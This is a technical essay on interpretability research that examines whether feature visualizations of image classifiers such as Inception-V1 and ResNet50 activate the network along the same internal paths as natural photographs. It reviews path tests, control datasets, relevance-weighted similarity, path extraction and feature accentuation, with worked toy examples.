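Visualizations of class units in Inception-V1 failed the test through most of the network. Geirhos and colleagues found that normalized similarity stays near 0 for roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rises only in the last third. In many early and middle layers, photographs of cats resemble visualizations of the cat unit about as little as they resemble photographs of flowers, airplanes or pizzas.

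Two thirds of the 138 layers and sublayers is 92. Nearly all 138 belong to the nine Inception modules, so the boundary falls in about the sixth module, though smoothing the curve blurs its exact position. Even a good visualization may differ from photographs in the earliest layers, but this mismatch continues for several modules past the second, which already contains detectors for fur and crude heads.

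### Raw and normalized values

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues conclude on their conference poster that visualizations take "very different paths" from natural images throughout the first two thirds of the network. Because even photographs from different classes can share some active units, a normalized similarity of 0 supports a slightly narrower claim, that visualizations in these layers lack the extra similarity that photographs gain from showing the same kind of object.

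The raw curves are needed to see how large that extra similarity is. Suppose that in one layer, photographs of the same class have a similarity of 0.32 and photographs of different classes have a similarity of 0.30. A visualization at 0.30 gets a normalized value of 0, although it is only 0.02 below the same-class level. In a layer where the two levels are 0.60 and 0.20, a normalized value of 0 would mean a shortfall of 0.40. Apart from the few layers that Geirhos and colleagues left out, the normalized curve gives small and large shortfalls the same weight. However, *Feature Accentuation* reports that raw values vary a great deal between neighboring layers of different types, so a sudden drop from one sublayer to the next need not mean that the paths diverge there.

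Pearson correlation and cosine similarity also agree with this result, which rules out one possible artifact. Spearman correlation weights the order of the many weakly active units as heavily as the order of the strongly active ones, so differences among weak activations could in principle have caused the low values. But cosine similarity depends mostly on the large activations.

### Why similarity rises near the end

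Activation maximization pushes the end of the path toward agreement whatever happens earlier, so the rise in the last third does not by itself show that visualizations eventually join the natural route. A correctly classified photograph of a cat gives the cat unit the highest score in the last layer, and the optimization raises that same score. Inception-V1 computes the score as w · h + b, where h is a list of 1,024 channel averages from one step earlier. Since w and b are fixed, the optimization can raise the score only by moving h further in the direction of w. Photographs of cats also tend to have an h that points partly in this direction, since this is how the network recognizes them.

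This alone can produce a high similarity. Suppose that the activations of every cat photograph have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with w, that those of the visualization have 0.9, and that the images have nothing else in common. Two photographs then have a similarity of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while a photograph and the visualization have 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If photographs of different classes have a similarity of 0, the normalized similarity is

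(0.45 − 0) / (0.25 − 0) = 1.8

The visualization would seem more typical of cats than real photographs of cats, purely because the objective rewards one direction. Real photographs of cats have more in common than that direction, so the effect on real values would be smaller.

The effect also weakens with distance from the class unit. Many different patterns in one layer lead to the same pattern in the next, so the search is less constrained in each earlier layer. If visualizations followed a different path that joined the natural one only because both lead to the same unit, similarity would still rise gradually toward the end. It would also rise if visualizations contained ears and eyes that late units detect in both kinds of image. The correlations are consistent with both explanations, and Geirhos and colleagues caution that higher similarity in the later layers doesn't mean the activations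 arose along the same paths. The early and middle layers are better evidence because the objective constrains them less.

### Unfamiliar photographs as a control

A reviewer asked Geirhos and colleagues whether visualizations fail the test only because they are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the network's training data. If any unfamiliar image caused disorderly activations, the low similarity would be weak evidence about visualizations in particular.

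Geirhos and colleagues checked this with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard networks lose roughly 10–15% in accuracy on it. NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) shares no class with ImageNet and is meant to test whether networks can detect unfamiliar input. For each collection, the researchers calculated new reference levels from its photographs and placed the existing similarity between visualizations and ImageNet photographs on the new scale. If unfamiliarity were the cause, the same-class level should drop sharply and the visualizations should score much higher.

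In all but the last few layers, photographs of the same class in both collections still resembled each other far more than visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs of their class. Two NINCO photographs of an object the network was not trained to recognize therefore cause more similar activations than a photograph and a visualization of a class it was trained on.

Geirhos and colleagues cautiously conclude that either unfamiliarity plays no role, or visualizations are much further from the training data than even NINCO is. The second possibility is quite plausible. They trained a small classifier to tell photographs from visualizations, and it was right for 99.49% of held-out images, even though the visualizations included unfinished ones from many stages of the optimization. It remained as accurate when they switched off the random shifts, rotations and rescaling, even though this changed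 the visualizations substantially. However, high accuracy shows a consistent difference, but not necessarily a large one, because the classifier could rely on a single telltale texture.

The control also has a gap, because both photographs in a NINCO pair come from the same unfamiliar collection, whereas the main test pairs an unfamiliar image with a familiar one. If unfamiliarity changed activations in a consistent way, two NINCO photographs would share the change and still match. A closer control would pair ImageNet photographs with drawings of the same class, which keep the object but change its colors and textures. If the drawings matched the photographs from the middle layers onward, an unnatural appearance alone could not explain why visualizations don't match them.

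The assumption behind feature visualization fails under either explanation, because the optimized images still activate different units from natural images. The cause matters for a possible remedy, since if the problem is distance from the training data, optimized images that stay closer to photographs might pass the test.

### Conventional visualizations on other networks

The agreement in late layers may not hold in every network. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) compared several kinds of visualization on five newer networks, mainly to evaluate their own method, which matches the activations of photographs instead of maximizing a unit's activation. Their conventional baseline was activation maximization with the Fourier description of the image. They generated three images for each of the 1,000 class units and recorded how often each network assigned an image to the intended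 class. Two of the five networks are vision transformers (ViTs), which divide the image into patches and let every patch exchange information with all the others.

| Network | Assigned to the intended class, 224 × 224 pixels | 1,024 × 1,024 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 21.3% | 3.4% |
| ConvNeXt-base | 60.1% | 14.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 15.5% | 1.8% |
| ViT-L-16 | 25.3% | not reported |
| ViT-L-32 | 17.0% | not reported |

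The 21.3% figure for ResNet50 represents 639 of 3,000 images. Görgün and colleagues plotted the activations in ResNet50's second-to-last layer for five dog breeds using t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional data to two dimensions and places similar items close together. The photographs formed five separate clusters, while the Fourier visualizations of all five breeds fell on a single point away from any photograph.

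This seems to conflict with the late agreement on Inception-V1, especially since the objective should favor such agreement. The measures may explain part of the conflict. A network assigns an image to a class only if that class's score exceeds 999 others, while the objective raises one score without preventing the others from rising too. A visualization of one terrier breed could raise the scores of many terrier breeds and get the wrong label, but still have final-layer activations that correlate well with those of a terrier photograph. The t-SNE plot may also reflect the overall size of the activations, which correlation ignores.

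Similarity between classes does not explain every error. Görgün and colleagues suspect that irrelevant features in the images cause others. One of their examples is a visualization of a Maltese dog made with MACO, a variant of the Fourier method introduced in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023). MACO fixes the strength of each wave at the average for photographs and adjusts only the wave's position. ResNet50 classified the image as a silky terrier with a probability of 41%, and coral reef came second at 20%.

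Cropping is another possible explanation. Görgün and colleagues used MACO's settings for the Fourier images too. At every step, the program added noise, took a random crop covering 25% of the image on average, and enlarged it to the network's input size. The search therefore optimized mostly fragments, while the classification test used the whole image. A pattern that filled a fragment during the search would appear small in the finished image, probably alongside many copies. This is consistent with Görgün and colleagues' description of the Fourier images as highly repetitive. Geirhos and colleagues' method only shifts, turns and slightly rescales the image, so the network receives nearly all of it at each step.

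Experiments by Fel and colleagues on the vision transformer FlexiViT show that such disturbances can greatly lower a visualization's class score. The score of MACO visualizations rose from 5.05 to 8.18 without random crops, and to 11.7 without added noise as well. Ordinary Fourier visualizations scored 3.22 with a different set of ten disturbances and 12.4 without them. The disturbances had made the images somewhat more similar to photographs, so there was a trade-off between realism and a high class score.

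Fel and colleagues also made Fourier visualizations for 500 classes of another network, ResNetV2, using the ten standard disturbances instead of crops. They showed these to six other classifiers, which recognized the intended class in 20% to 64% of cases. Those classifiers should do worse than the network the images were optimized for, so ResNet50's 21.3% on its own visualizations looks low. Optimized images can score higher, since two other optimization methods in the comparison by Görgün and colleagues reached 100% on ResNet50. But nobody has measured the effect of the crops by generating the same visualizations with and without them and classifying both sets.

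The choice of network also matters. With the same settings, the share of correctly assigned images ranged from 15.5% to 60.1% across the networks tested, which did not include Inception-V1. Fel and colleagues found that Fourier visualizations of a ViT contain far more fine grain than photographs do, which they did not observe with older networks such as VGG. Crops and architecture are both plausible reasons for the difference, but the available data don't show how much each contributes. The late agreement on Inception-V1 is best treated as specific to that network and recipe.

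### Whether visualizations are extreme inputs

Visualizations are often thought to excite their units more than any photograph could. Görgün and colleagues tested this for 90 inner units of ResNet50, with a measure from *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating verbal descriptions of units. The mean activation difference is

MAD = (mean for visualizations − mean for control photographs) / standard deviation for control photographs

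Görgün and colleagues' controls were the 50 ImageNet photographs that excite each unit most. Fourier visualizations had an average MAD of −0.81, so their activations were typically lower than those of the controls. A randomly chosen visualization had a 0.31 probability of exciting the unit more than a randomly chosen control photograph, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

The top 50 photographs come from a collection of more than a million, so a visualization can fall short of them and still excite the unit more than almost every other photograph. If the 50 activations lie close together, a shortfall of 0.81 standard deviations may also be small in absolute terms.

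Even so, the result differs from what Geirhos and colleagues found in the same architecture. In a ResNet-50 layer with 512 channels, there was a large gap between the activations that visualizations and photographs cause. They exploited this gap by adding a signal to each channel that stayed at zero for photographs and appeared only at higher activations. The visualizations of all 512 channels became nearly identical, while the network's accuracy on photographs did not change. The optimization must therefore have pushed activations well beyond the range that photographs cause.

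The two groups may have studied different layers and summarized a channel's activations differently, but a difference in architecture can't explain this disagreement. The crops are again a plausible cause, because the search maximizes the response to enlarged fragments, while the measurement uses the finished image. Training also matters, since Geirhos and colleagues found a smaller gap in a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial examples. For some of its units, a few photographs caused slightly higher activations than the visualizations did.

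Whether visualizations are extreme inputs thus depends on the network and how the images are optimized. The path test works even if they aren't extreme, since an image can reach an ordinary activation by an unusual route. The measurements by Görgün and colleagues do not show which route their images took. They do show that an optimized image can fail to activate its unit strongly, and that the network can fail to classify it as the intended class. A user should check for both problems before interpreting the image.

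### Repetitions of the test

*Feature Accentuation* appears to contain the only published repetition of the path test, using 50 classes. Across most layers, conventional visualizations again had a low correlation with photographs of their class, compared with the correlation among the photographs. The paper gives few details of how it produced these visualizations, but the result makes it less likely that the original finding was due to an unlucky choice of ten classes. The network was again Inception-V1, so the result does not extend the finding to other architectures.

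Nobody seems to have published results of the test on a vision transformer, or on any other unmanipulated network, by the end of 2026, although Geirhos and colleagues recommended it as a routine check for new visualization methods. Suitable images would be easy to obtain, since Zhu and Cangelosi, for example, have produced visualizations for inner and final layers of both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

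The nearest substitute is Fel and colleagues' measurement of the distance between visualizations and photographs of the same class in a network's intermediate layers. The distance was smaller for MACO visualizations than for Fourier visualizations: 1,473 versus 1,815 on FlexiViT, 1,097 versus 1,817 on another ViT, and 1,248 versus 1,837 on ResNetV2. Fel and colleagues give no corresponding distance for photographs of the same class or of different classes, so it is unclear whether even 1,097 is close to the natural level.

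Zhang and McMillan compared activations layer by layer in four combinations of network and dataset, but they used partly masked photographs instead of visualizations. Masks optimized without constraining inner activations moved those activations further from the intact photograph's than constrained masks did, and the broad pattern was the same in all four combinations. This makes it more likely that optimizing an image for the output alone also disturbs the inner layers of networks other than Inception-V1. No one has measured how far a visualization that starts from noise would depart from the route natural images take in those networks.

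## What activation similarity can miss about a path

Path similarity can mislead because it includes activations that have no effect on the chosen unit. The activations for two images may correlate poorly even though both images excite the unit through exactly the same inputs, or correlate well even though the images excite it through different inputs.

### Two cases with six units

Suppose a layer has six units, and a target unit in the next layer reads only the first two, with equal weight:

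u = a₁ + a₂

In the first case, a photograph produces the activations (4, 3, 9, 1, 0, 0) and a visualization produces (4, 3, 0, 0, 8, 7). Both give u = 7, with 4 from unit 1 and 3 from unit 2, so they drive the target in the same way. But the other four units respond very differently. The ranks are (5, 4, 6, 3, 1.5, 1.5) and (4, 3, 1.5, 1.5, 6, 5), and their correlation is −11.5/17, or about −0.68.

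In the second case, the photograph produces activations (4, 0, 9, 8, 7, 1) and the visualization produces (0, 4, 9, 8, 7, 1). Both images give u = 4, the photograph only through unit 1 and the visualization only through unit 2. Units 1 and 2 each change rank by 2 and the other units keep their ranks, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 × 8/210, or about 0.77.

| Case | Spearman | Pearson | Cosine | Inputs to the target |
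|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.68 | −0.64 | 0.21 | identical |
| Second | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.92 | no overlap |

All three measures rank the two cases in the wrong order. Geirhos and colleagues reached the same conclusion about Inception-V1 with each measure, but all three are calculated from the same list of activations, so their agreement can't show that these activations reflect the path.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, require a similarity measure to react to changes that affect what a network does and ignore changes that don't. A correlation over all six units reacts to an irrelevant change in the first case and misses a relevant one in the second. Ding and colleagues tested measures for comparing different networks and found that each had weaknesses and that in some settings all of them failed.

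Theory gives a reason to expect such failures. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study networks that compute W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁x is the list of inner activations. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹ changes the inner activations but leaves every output the same. In one example, they chose weights that still solved the task but arranged the inner activations for a set of items in the shape of an elephant. They also show that networks can have similar inner activations but compute different functions. If a network has to tolerate noise in its weights, its inner activations can vary less without changing its outputs.

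The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) concludes that measures of activation similarity generally need not correlate with measures of functional similarity. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports a closer link, in which similar representations are sufficient but not necessary for similar function.

The path test has an advantage over these comparisons because both images pass through one network with fixed weights. If two images cause identical activations in one layer, they also cause identical activations in every later layer. But activations with a correlation of 0.77 are well short of identical, and even identical activations don't show whether earlier layers processed the two images the same way.

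Geirhos and colleagues describe their test as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a visualization. They compare it to an X-ray, which can reveal a fracture but can't guarantee that a blood test will be normal. Passing is not enough, as the second case shows. An image can also fail even though it excites the target through exactly the inputs that a photograph uses, as in the first case.

### Do photographs face the same penalties?

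The first case matters most for the main finding, the near-zero similarity in the first two thirds of Inception-V1. If visualizations and photographs differ mainly in activations that hardly affect the class unit, the network could still process both along the same path.

One reply is that irrelevant activity, such as responses to different backgrounds, also lowers the similarity between photographs. Suppose it scales down the similarity due to shared content by the same factor c for every pair of images. Then s_same − s_diff = cS and s_vis − s_diff = cV, where S and V are the differences without irrelevant activity. The normalized similarity is cV/cS = V/S, so the reduction cancels out.

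It doesn't cancel if the penalty is heavier for visualizations. Suppose a tenth of a layer's units matter to the class unit. If these units and the rest have the same average activation and the same spread, the correlation over the whole layer is the weighted average of the correlations in the two groups:

| Pair | Relevant units (10%) | Other units (90%) | Whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one class | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.26 |
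| Photographs of different classes | 0 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Photograph and visualization | 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The visualization matches the relevant units as well as another photograph of the class does, but its normalized similarity is about 0 because a moderate difference in irrelevant activity hides the match. Visualizations could plausibly differ in this way, since their colors and textures are unlike those of photographs.

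Comparing activation maps position by position can lower the measured similarity between two images that contain the same feature in different places. If an ear detector's activations at six positions are (0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0) for one photograph and (0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0) for another, their correlation is −0.2, although each photograph contains one ear. The size of this effect depends on the layer. Moving an object by 16 pixels moves its pattern by eight positions in the 112 × 112 maps of Inception-V1's first layer, but by only half a position in the 7 × 7 maps of the last module.

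Differences in where features appear also lower the similarity between photographs, so normalization removes this effect if visualizations place their features in similar locations. But visualizations often repeat a feature all over the image, while a photograph of a dog usually shows two ears close together. Averaging each channel over its positions before computing the correlation would remove most of the problem, but the measure would then ignore how the parts are arranged, which may be part of what a later unit detects.

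The normalized value is unstable where s_same and s_diff are close. This is probably worst in the early layers, because photographs of cats and airplanes both contain edges and color contrasts. But random errors would scatter the values to both sides of their true level, so they are unlikely to keep the smoothed curve near 0 across some 90 layers. The instability is therefore a better reason to distrust individual points than to distrust the overall shape.

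The narrow choice of targets is harder to defend, because even the larger repetition in *Feature Accentuation* covered only class units of Inception-V1. Researchers also use visualizations to study inner units. These have fewer layers before them, and first-layer units have none, so an optimized image has fewer opportunities to leave the route that natural images take. The results for class units therefore don't show how far a visualization of a fur detector in the fifth layer would depart from that route.

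### Weighting activations by relevance

A measure would capture the path better if it counted each activation only as much as it affects the target. Görgün and colleagues do this by multiplying each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributed to the target's activation. They compute relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). In its basic form, LRP starts with the target's activation and passes it backward through the network, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to each input's activation times its connection weight.

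They illustrate the difference with a unit in ResNet50 that detects an ear. They traced relevance from this unit back to an earlier block, where two channels were strongly active. One responded to the ears and the other to the background, but only the ear channel was relevant to the ear unit. A correlation of raw activations would treat both channels the same way. Irrelevant activity can also be systematic. Many photographs of birds contain grass, so a grass channel may respond to most of the photographs that activate a beak detector without contributing to the detector's activation.

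In the first six-unit case, both images have relevance values of (4, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0). Multiplying these by the activations gives (16, 9, 0, 0, 0, 0) for each image, so the correlation is 1. In the second case, the products are (16, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 16, 0, 0, 0, 0). Their correlation is −0.2, as it is for any two single-unit paths that don't overlap in a six-unit layer. The weighted measure therefore correctly ranks the first case as more similar.

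Görgün and colleagues use these products to guide an optimization. A path test could also use them in place of the activations in all three comparisons, with the same normalization. Its result would then depend on how accurate the relevance estimates are. In the earlier toy unit, u = ReLU(a + b − 1), the dog photograph gives a = 3 and b = 0. A common estimate of a's contribution is its activation times its gradient, which is 3 here. But setting a to 0 lowers u by only 2, from 2 to 0, because the ReLU outputs 0 for negative totals. Such errors can occur in every layer of a deep network.

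### Extracting the units an image depends on

Path-extraction methods select the units or connections that a network needs for its response to an image. Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, multiply every channel's activations by an adjustable gate λ. For each image, they search for the gates that minimize

L + γΣλ, with every λ ≥ 0

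Here L measures how far the class probabilities are from those of the original network, and the second term pushes the gates toward zero. The gates start at 1, and the channels whose gates stay above zero after 30 steps form the image's critical path. On VGG-16, an older image classifier, this path contained 13.5% of the channels on average, and the network's top prediction stayed the same.

Wang and colleagues also tried removing the least active channels first. The top prediction changed when about 89% of the channels were still left, which suggests that the size of an activation is a poor guide to its importance. The comparison somewhat favors the gates, though, because they can amplify the remaining channels as well as suppress others.

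To check that the paths mattered, the researchers switched off parts of them in the original network. Switching off the most critical 1% of path channels, or 0.13% of all channels, reduced accuracy by about 34 percentage points.

A method can preserve the network's output without finding the path an image originally took. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, point out that removing one unit can activate another. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(p − q) outputs 0 when p = 3 and q = 5, but 3 once q is removed. A method based only on the output could then include this unit in the path, even though it was inactive when the intact network processed the image.

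Khakzar and colleagues built an algorithm to exploit this effect. About 69% of the units it selected had originally been inactive, compared with about 8% for Wang and colleagues' method with gates starting at 1. Khakzar and colleagues recommend choosing units by their estimated contribution instead, which is always zero for an inactive unit. *NPC* (2022) similarly defines a path as the units with the highest relevance in each layer.

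Khakzar and colleagues estimated contributions in two ways and measured how much the resulting paths overlapped. The overlap was smallest in the early layers and grew toward the final ones. A path test based on contributions would therefore be least certain in the early layers, where visualizations and photographs seem to differ most.

A list of units also doesn't show which connections an image uses. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) score kernels, the small filters that each connect one channel to a channel in the next layer. They score each kernel by the average magnitude of activation times gradient in the map it produces, and keep the highest-scoring ones. For one channel of AlexNet, an early image classifier, 13 of the 12,864 preceding kernels were enough to produce activations that correlated highly with the original ones across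 2,000 images.

More recent methods extract circuits, small subnetworks that carry out a particular task. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) build several circuits for a single photograph, each tied to one visual concept. They do this by checking how strongly units depend on one another and whether they respond to related content. According to *EXP-CAM* (2025), Rajaram and colleagues (2024) extracted subnetworks that recognize particular concepts and showed that targeted edits to them could change a network's predictions.

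Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, extract connections in vision transformers. They pair each photograph with a copy in which an inpainting program has replaced the object with plausible background. Connections inside a candidate circuit carry the signals from the original photograph, and all other connections carry those from the copy. The method removes connections one by one, as long as this has little effect on the score of the correct class. The circuit counts as faithful if

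M(E) − M(E_C) ≤ ε

where M is the performance on the task, E is the set of all connections, E_C is the circuit and ε is a small tolerance. The inpainted copies give the unused connections more natural signals than zeros would.

### Optimized images and extracted paths

Researchers have developed these methods mainly for photographs, but some have applied them to optimized images. Wang and colleagues extracted the paths of adversarial images and correlated their gates with those of ordinary photographs, layer by layer. This closely resembles the path test, with gates in place of activations. In successive layers, the adversarial image's path became less like the original photograph's and more like those of the attack's target class. The change was hard to see when the two classes were similar, as with tabby and tiger cats. The same procedure could compare visualizations with photographs.

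Khakzar and colleagues generated images in a network restricted to a single photograph's path. For a photograph of figs, optimization in the full network produced features of the class "fig". Optimization using only the units that the photograph had activated produced an image resembling the photograph. With only the 2% of units that contributed most, the image showed mainly the figs. Most paths from methods that preserve only the network's output gave images resembling noise, which supports the objection to those methods.

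In *SPADE*, Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues (2023) also restrict the network before they make a visualization. They run altered copies of one photograph through the network and record each layer's inputs X and outputs Y. For each layer, they search for a sparse set of weights W that minimizes ‖WX − Y‖², so the layer responds to the photograph almost as before with far fewer connections. In one example, the network had misclassified a photograph of a matchstick as a lighter. The ordinary visualization of the lighter unit did not help explain the error, but the one from the reduced network showed a pattern like a match head.

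Moakhar and colleagues also asked 24 volunteers to identify which of two image regions excited a class unit, using visualizations as a guide. The volunteers chose correctly 69.8% of the time with visualizations from the reduced network and 56.7% of the time with ordinary ones. A separate method had determined the correct answers from the full network, so the reduced network's visualizations were informative about the full network.

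Both experiments create a new image after the other routes have been removed, so they don't show which route an ordinary visualization takes. A simple extension would be to run an ordinary visualization through the network reduced to a photograph's path. If the visualization still excited the unit strongly, that path would be sufficient for it too. Moakhar and colleagues leave to future work the related question of whether their method can handle networks that send photographs and visualizations through different gated pathways.

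### The missing causal test

The most direct test would be to silence the units that the target's response to photographs depends on and check whether a visualization still excites the target. No one appears to have published this test for feature visualizations. The closest result is Zhang and McMillan's finding that optimized masks on photographs kept most of their class score after this kind of silencing.

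*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) tested a different causal question, whether people shown visualizations of a unit could judge which of two manipulated images would activate it more. Visualizations helped substantially compared with having no reference images, but not compared with natural examples. The experiment measured what people learn from the images and did not intervene on units inside the network.

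An experiment by Hamblin and colleagues, who studied an AlexNet channel that responds to both terriers and metal cylinders, could serve as a template. They extracted the kernels that best preserved the channel's response to terriers. As they removed more of the other kernels, the response to cylinders broke down earlier than the response to terriers. The reverse happened when they preserved the response to cylinders. The two sets of kernels were largely the same in the first layer but diverged after that. As a control, they split a mix of terrier and cylinder images at random into two halves, and the kernels selected for one half also preserved the response to the other.

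A test of visualizations would use photographs in place of the terriers and the visualization in place of the cylinders. A second group of photographs from the same class would serve as the control, since their response should survive as long as the first group's.

In both six-unit cases, silencing units would correctly show whether the photograph and the visualization use the same pathway. In the first, switching off units 1 and 2 lowers the target's activation from 7 to 0 for both images. In the second, the photograph relies on unit 1 alone, so switching off that unit lowers the target's activation from 4 to 0 for the photograph but leaves it at 4 for the visualization.

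A visualization may use the natural route even if it still activates the unit after that route is silenced. If a visualization gives the unit ReLU(a + b − 1) the inputs a = 3 and b = 9, the activation is 11. Silencing a, the only input that the dog photograph uses, reduces the activation only to 8, even though the visualization supplies all of the photograph's input through a. The test should therefore also run in reverse, by silencing the units that the visualization relies on and measuring the response to photographs.

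| Visualization, with the photographs' units off | Photographs, with the visualization's units off | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Response falls | Response falls | Both depend on largely the same units |
| Response persists | Response persists | The routes are separate |
| Response persists | Response falls | The visualization uses the natural route and an additional one |
| Response falls | Response persists | The visualization depends on part of the natural route, which photographs can do without |

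The first outcome in Inception-V1's early and middle layers would suggest that the low correlations there come mostly from irrelevant activity. The second would confirm that visualizations take a different causal route. The other two would mean that the routes partly overlap. A single correlation can't distinguish partial overlap from a weak resemblance throughout the layer.

The result would depend on the intervention. Setting units to zero can activate previously silent ones, so researchers should check for newly active units and try replacing activations with those from inpainted photographs. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen units would show how much of the drop comes from general damage. For a unit with several natural routes, the test would need a separate group of photographs for each route, so that a visualization that follows a less common one isn't mistaken for one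 that follows an unnatural route.

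## Optimized images held close to the natural route

Feature accentuation is a variant of feature visualization that starts from a photograph instead of noise and penalizes large changes to the photograph's intermediate activations. Its images pass the path test on Inception-V1, and they match photographs of their class better than those photographs match one another. VITAL, by Görgün and colleagues, optimizes images to match the activations of photographs without trying to maximize the chosen unit's activation. Because both methods keep activations natural by design, it is hard to say how much passing the test would prove.

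### Starting from a photograph

Earlier attempts to start from a photograph usually ended in one of two ways. Without a limit on the changes, hallucinated shapes spread over the whole image. With a strict limit on the pixels, the image looked unchanged, as in an adversarial attack. Researchers had obtained better results only with networks trained to resist such attacks, or with the help of a separate image generator. *Feature Accentuation* needs neither, because it limits changes to the activations in one layer of the network under study. In the earlier notation, the problem is

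z\* = arg max [ f(τ(x)) − λ‖aₗ(τ(x)) − aₗ(τ(x₀))‖ ], with x = F⁻¹(z)

Here x₀ is the photograph, x is the image the program changes, and aₗ is the list of activations in layer l. The search begins at x = x₀, where the penalty is zero.

A change improves the total only if it raises the unit's activation by more than λ times the distance it adds. At λ = 2, for example, a change that adds 1 to the distance must add more than 2 to the activation. With λ = 0, the method is ordinary activation maximization starting from a photograph. With a very large λ, the photograph hardly changes. The range of λ that produces visible but limited changes was similar for 50 random photographs, but it differed between Inception-V1 and VGG11, an older classifier. Users can therefore choose λ once for each network and layer.

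At every step, the program takes 16 random crops, adds a little noise and averages the results. It crops the photograph in the same way as the changing image, because with different crops even an unaltered photograph would be penalized for differences between its own parts. Small crops sharpen details but can scatter tiny hallucinations over the image, so the researchers mix crops of many sizes. The steps also have to be small, because a step size that works well when starting from noise can move the image so far from the photograph at the start that it never returns.

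### What the penalty restricts

Pixel distance is a poor measure of how much an image has changed. Two plain gray images of n pixels whose shades differ by a small amount δ are δ√n apart. An image with stripes in both shades differs from each plain image in only half of its pixels, so its distance from either is δ√(n/2), about 29% less. By this measure the striped image lies between the two plain ones, although a person would pick it as the odd one out and an edge detector would respond only to it. A penalty on pixel distance therefore does little to prevent faint patterns across the background, which appeared in the researchers' images. A penalty in an early layer of the network mostly confined the changes to the relevant objects.

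The layer can also be too deep. Late layers discard much of the detail in an image, so very different images can have similar activations there. When the researchers applied the penalty in a late layer, the images became distorted. For the path test, they applied it in the first of the nine Inception modules.

Even in a suitable layer, the penalty limits how far activations move but not in which direction. In the toy unit u = ReLU(a + b − 1), a dog photograph gives (a, b) = (3, 0) and u = 2. If the penalty applies to a and b, moving to (5, 0) strengthens the fur detector's existing response, while moving to (3, 2) also activates the texture detector. Both changes raise u to 4 and cover a distance of 2, so the penalty does not favor the natural route. The path test can still distinguish them because other dog photographs have b = 0.

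### Results of the path test

The researchers accentuated each of the 1,751 photographs toward its own class in 100 steps, with λ set to 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. They then calculated Pearson correlations with the other photographs of the class and averaged them over pairs, layer by layer.

Accentuated images, which *Feature Accentuation* calls "super-natural", correlated more strongly with photographs of their class than those photographs did with one another. When optimization started from a photograph but had no penalty (λ = 0), the activations moved away from those of natural images and toward those of conventional visualizations, which had low correlations across most layers. Moderate penalties gave much higher correlations.

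Strong penalties gave excellent scores in the early layers but lower ones in the later layers, probably because they keep the image from changing enough. As λ grows, the result approaches the original photograph, and an average photograph by definition scores at the natural level. A weaker penalty lets the optimization strengthen late activations that photographs of the class share.

Raising λ also increased each image's correlation with its own starting photograph. The images did not have to match that photograph most closely to correlate most with the class as a whole, so they must have gained something that other photographs of the class share. The layer chosen for the penalty made little difference, though results were slightly worse at the first convolution and the eighth Inception module than at the layers between them.

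The researchers also produced accentuated images for AlexNet, VGG11, SqueezeNet and ResNet18, but judged these by eye instead of running the path test.

### How a score can exceed the natural level

It may seem odd that an altered photograph can resemble a class better than real photographs do. *Feature Accentuation* does not derive this result, but a simple model that is not part of the paper can reproduce it. Suppose that in some layer every photograph of a class causes the activations

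xᵢ = s + nᵢ

where s is a pattern shared by the whole class and nᵢ is independent variation from one photograph to the next, such as pose and background. If s has variance S across the units and each nᵢ has variance N, two photographs correlate at

r = S / (S + N)

The pure pattern s correlates with each photograph at

S / √(S(S + N)) = √(S / (S + N)) = √r

If two photographs correlate at r, the pure pattern correlates with each of them at √r, which is larger than r for any r between 0 and 1. For example, if the photographs correlate at 0.25, the pattern correlates with each at 0.5. The correlation is higher because the pattern, unlike a photograph, has no individual variation.

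Psychologists use the same relation in test theory, where the correlation between observed and true scores is the square root of the test's reliability. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) applies it to people's ratings of images to calculate how well any model could predict those ratings.

An accentuated image doesn't have to remove all individual variation to benefit from this effect. It only has to strengthen the shared pattern. If the optimization multiplies s by k and leaves the photograph's own variation n₀ in place, the activations are ks + n₀. With S = 1 and N = 3, so that r = 0.25, the correlations are:

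| Strength of the shared pattern, k | Correlation with other photographs of the class | Correlation with its own starting photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unaltered photograph) | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.64 |

Doubling the shared pattern increases the match with the class by half but barely reduces the match with the starting photograph. This fits the published results for moderate penalties, though real activations will not follow such a simple model exactly.

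For a large set of photographs, √r is also the highest average correlation that any image can have with them. Shifting and rescaling each photograph's activations to mean 0 and length 1 gives a list zᵢ, and the Pearson correlation of two photographs is the dot product of their lists. An image with the rescaled list v has an average correlation of v · z̄ with the photographs, where z̄ is the average of their lists. Since v has length 1, this cannot exceed the length of z̄, whose square is the average correlation between photographs, r.

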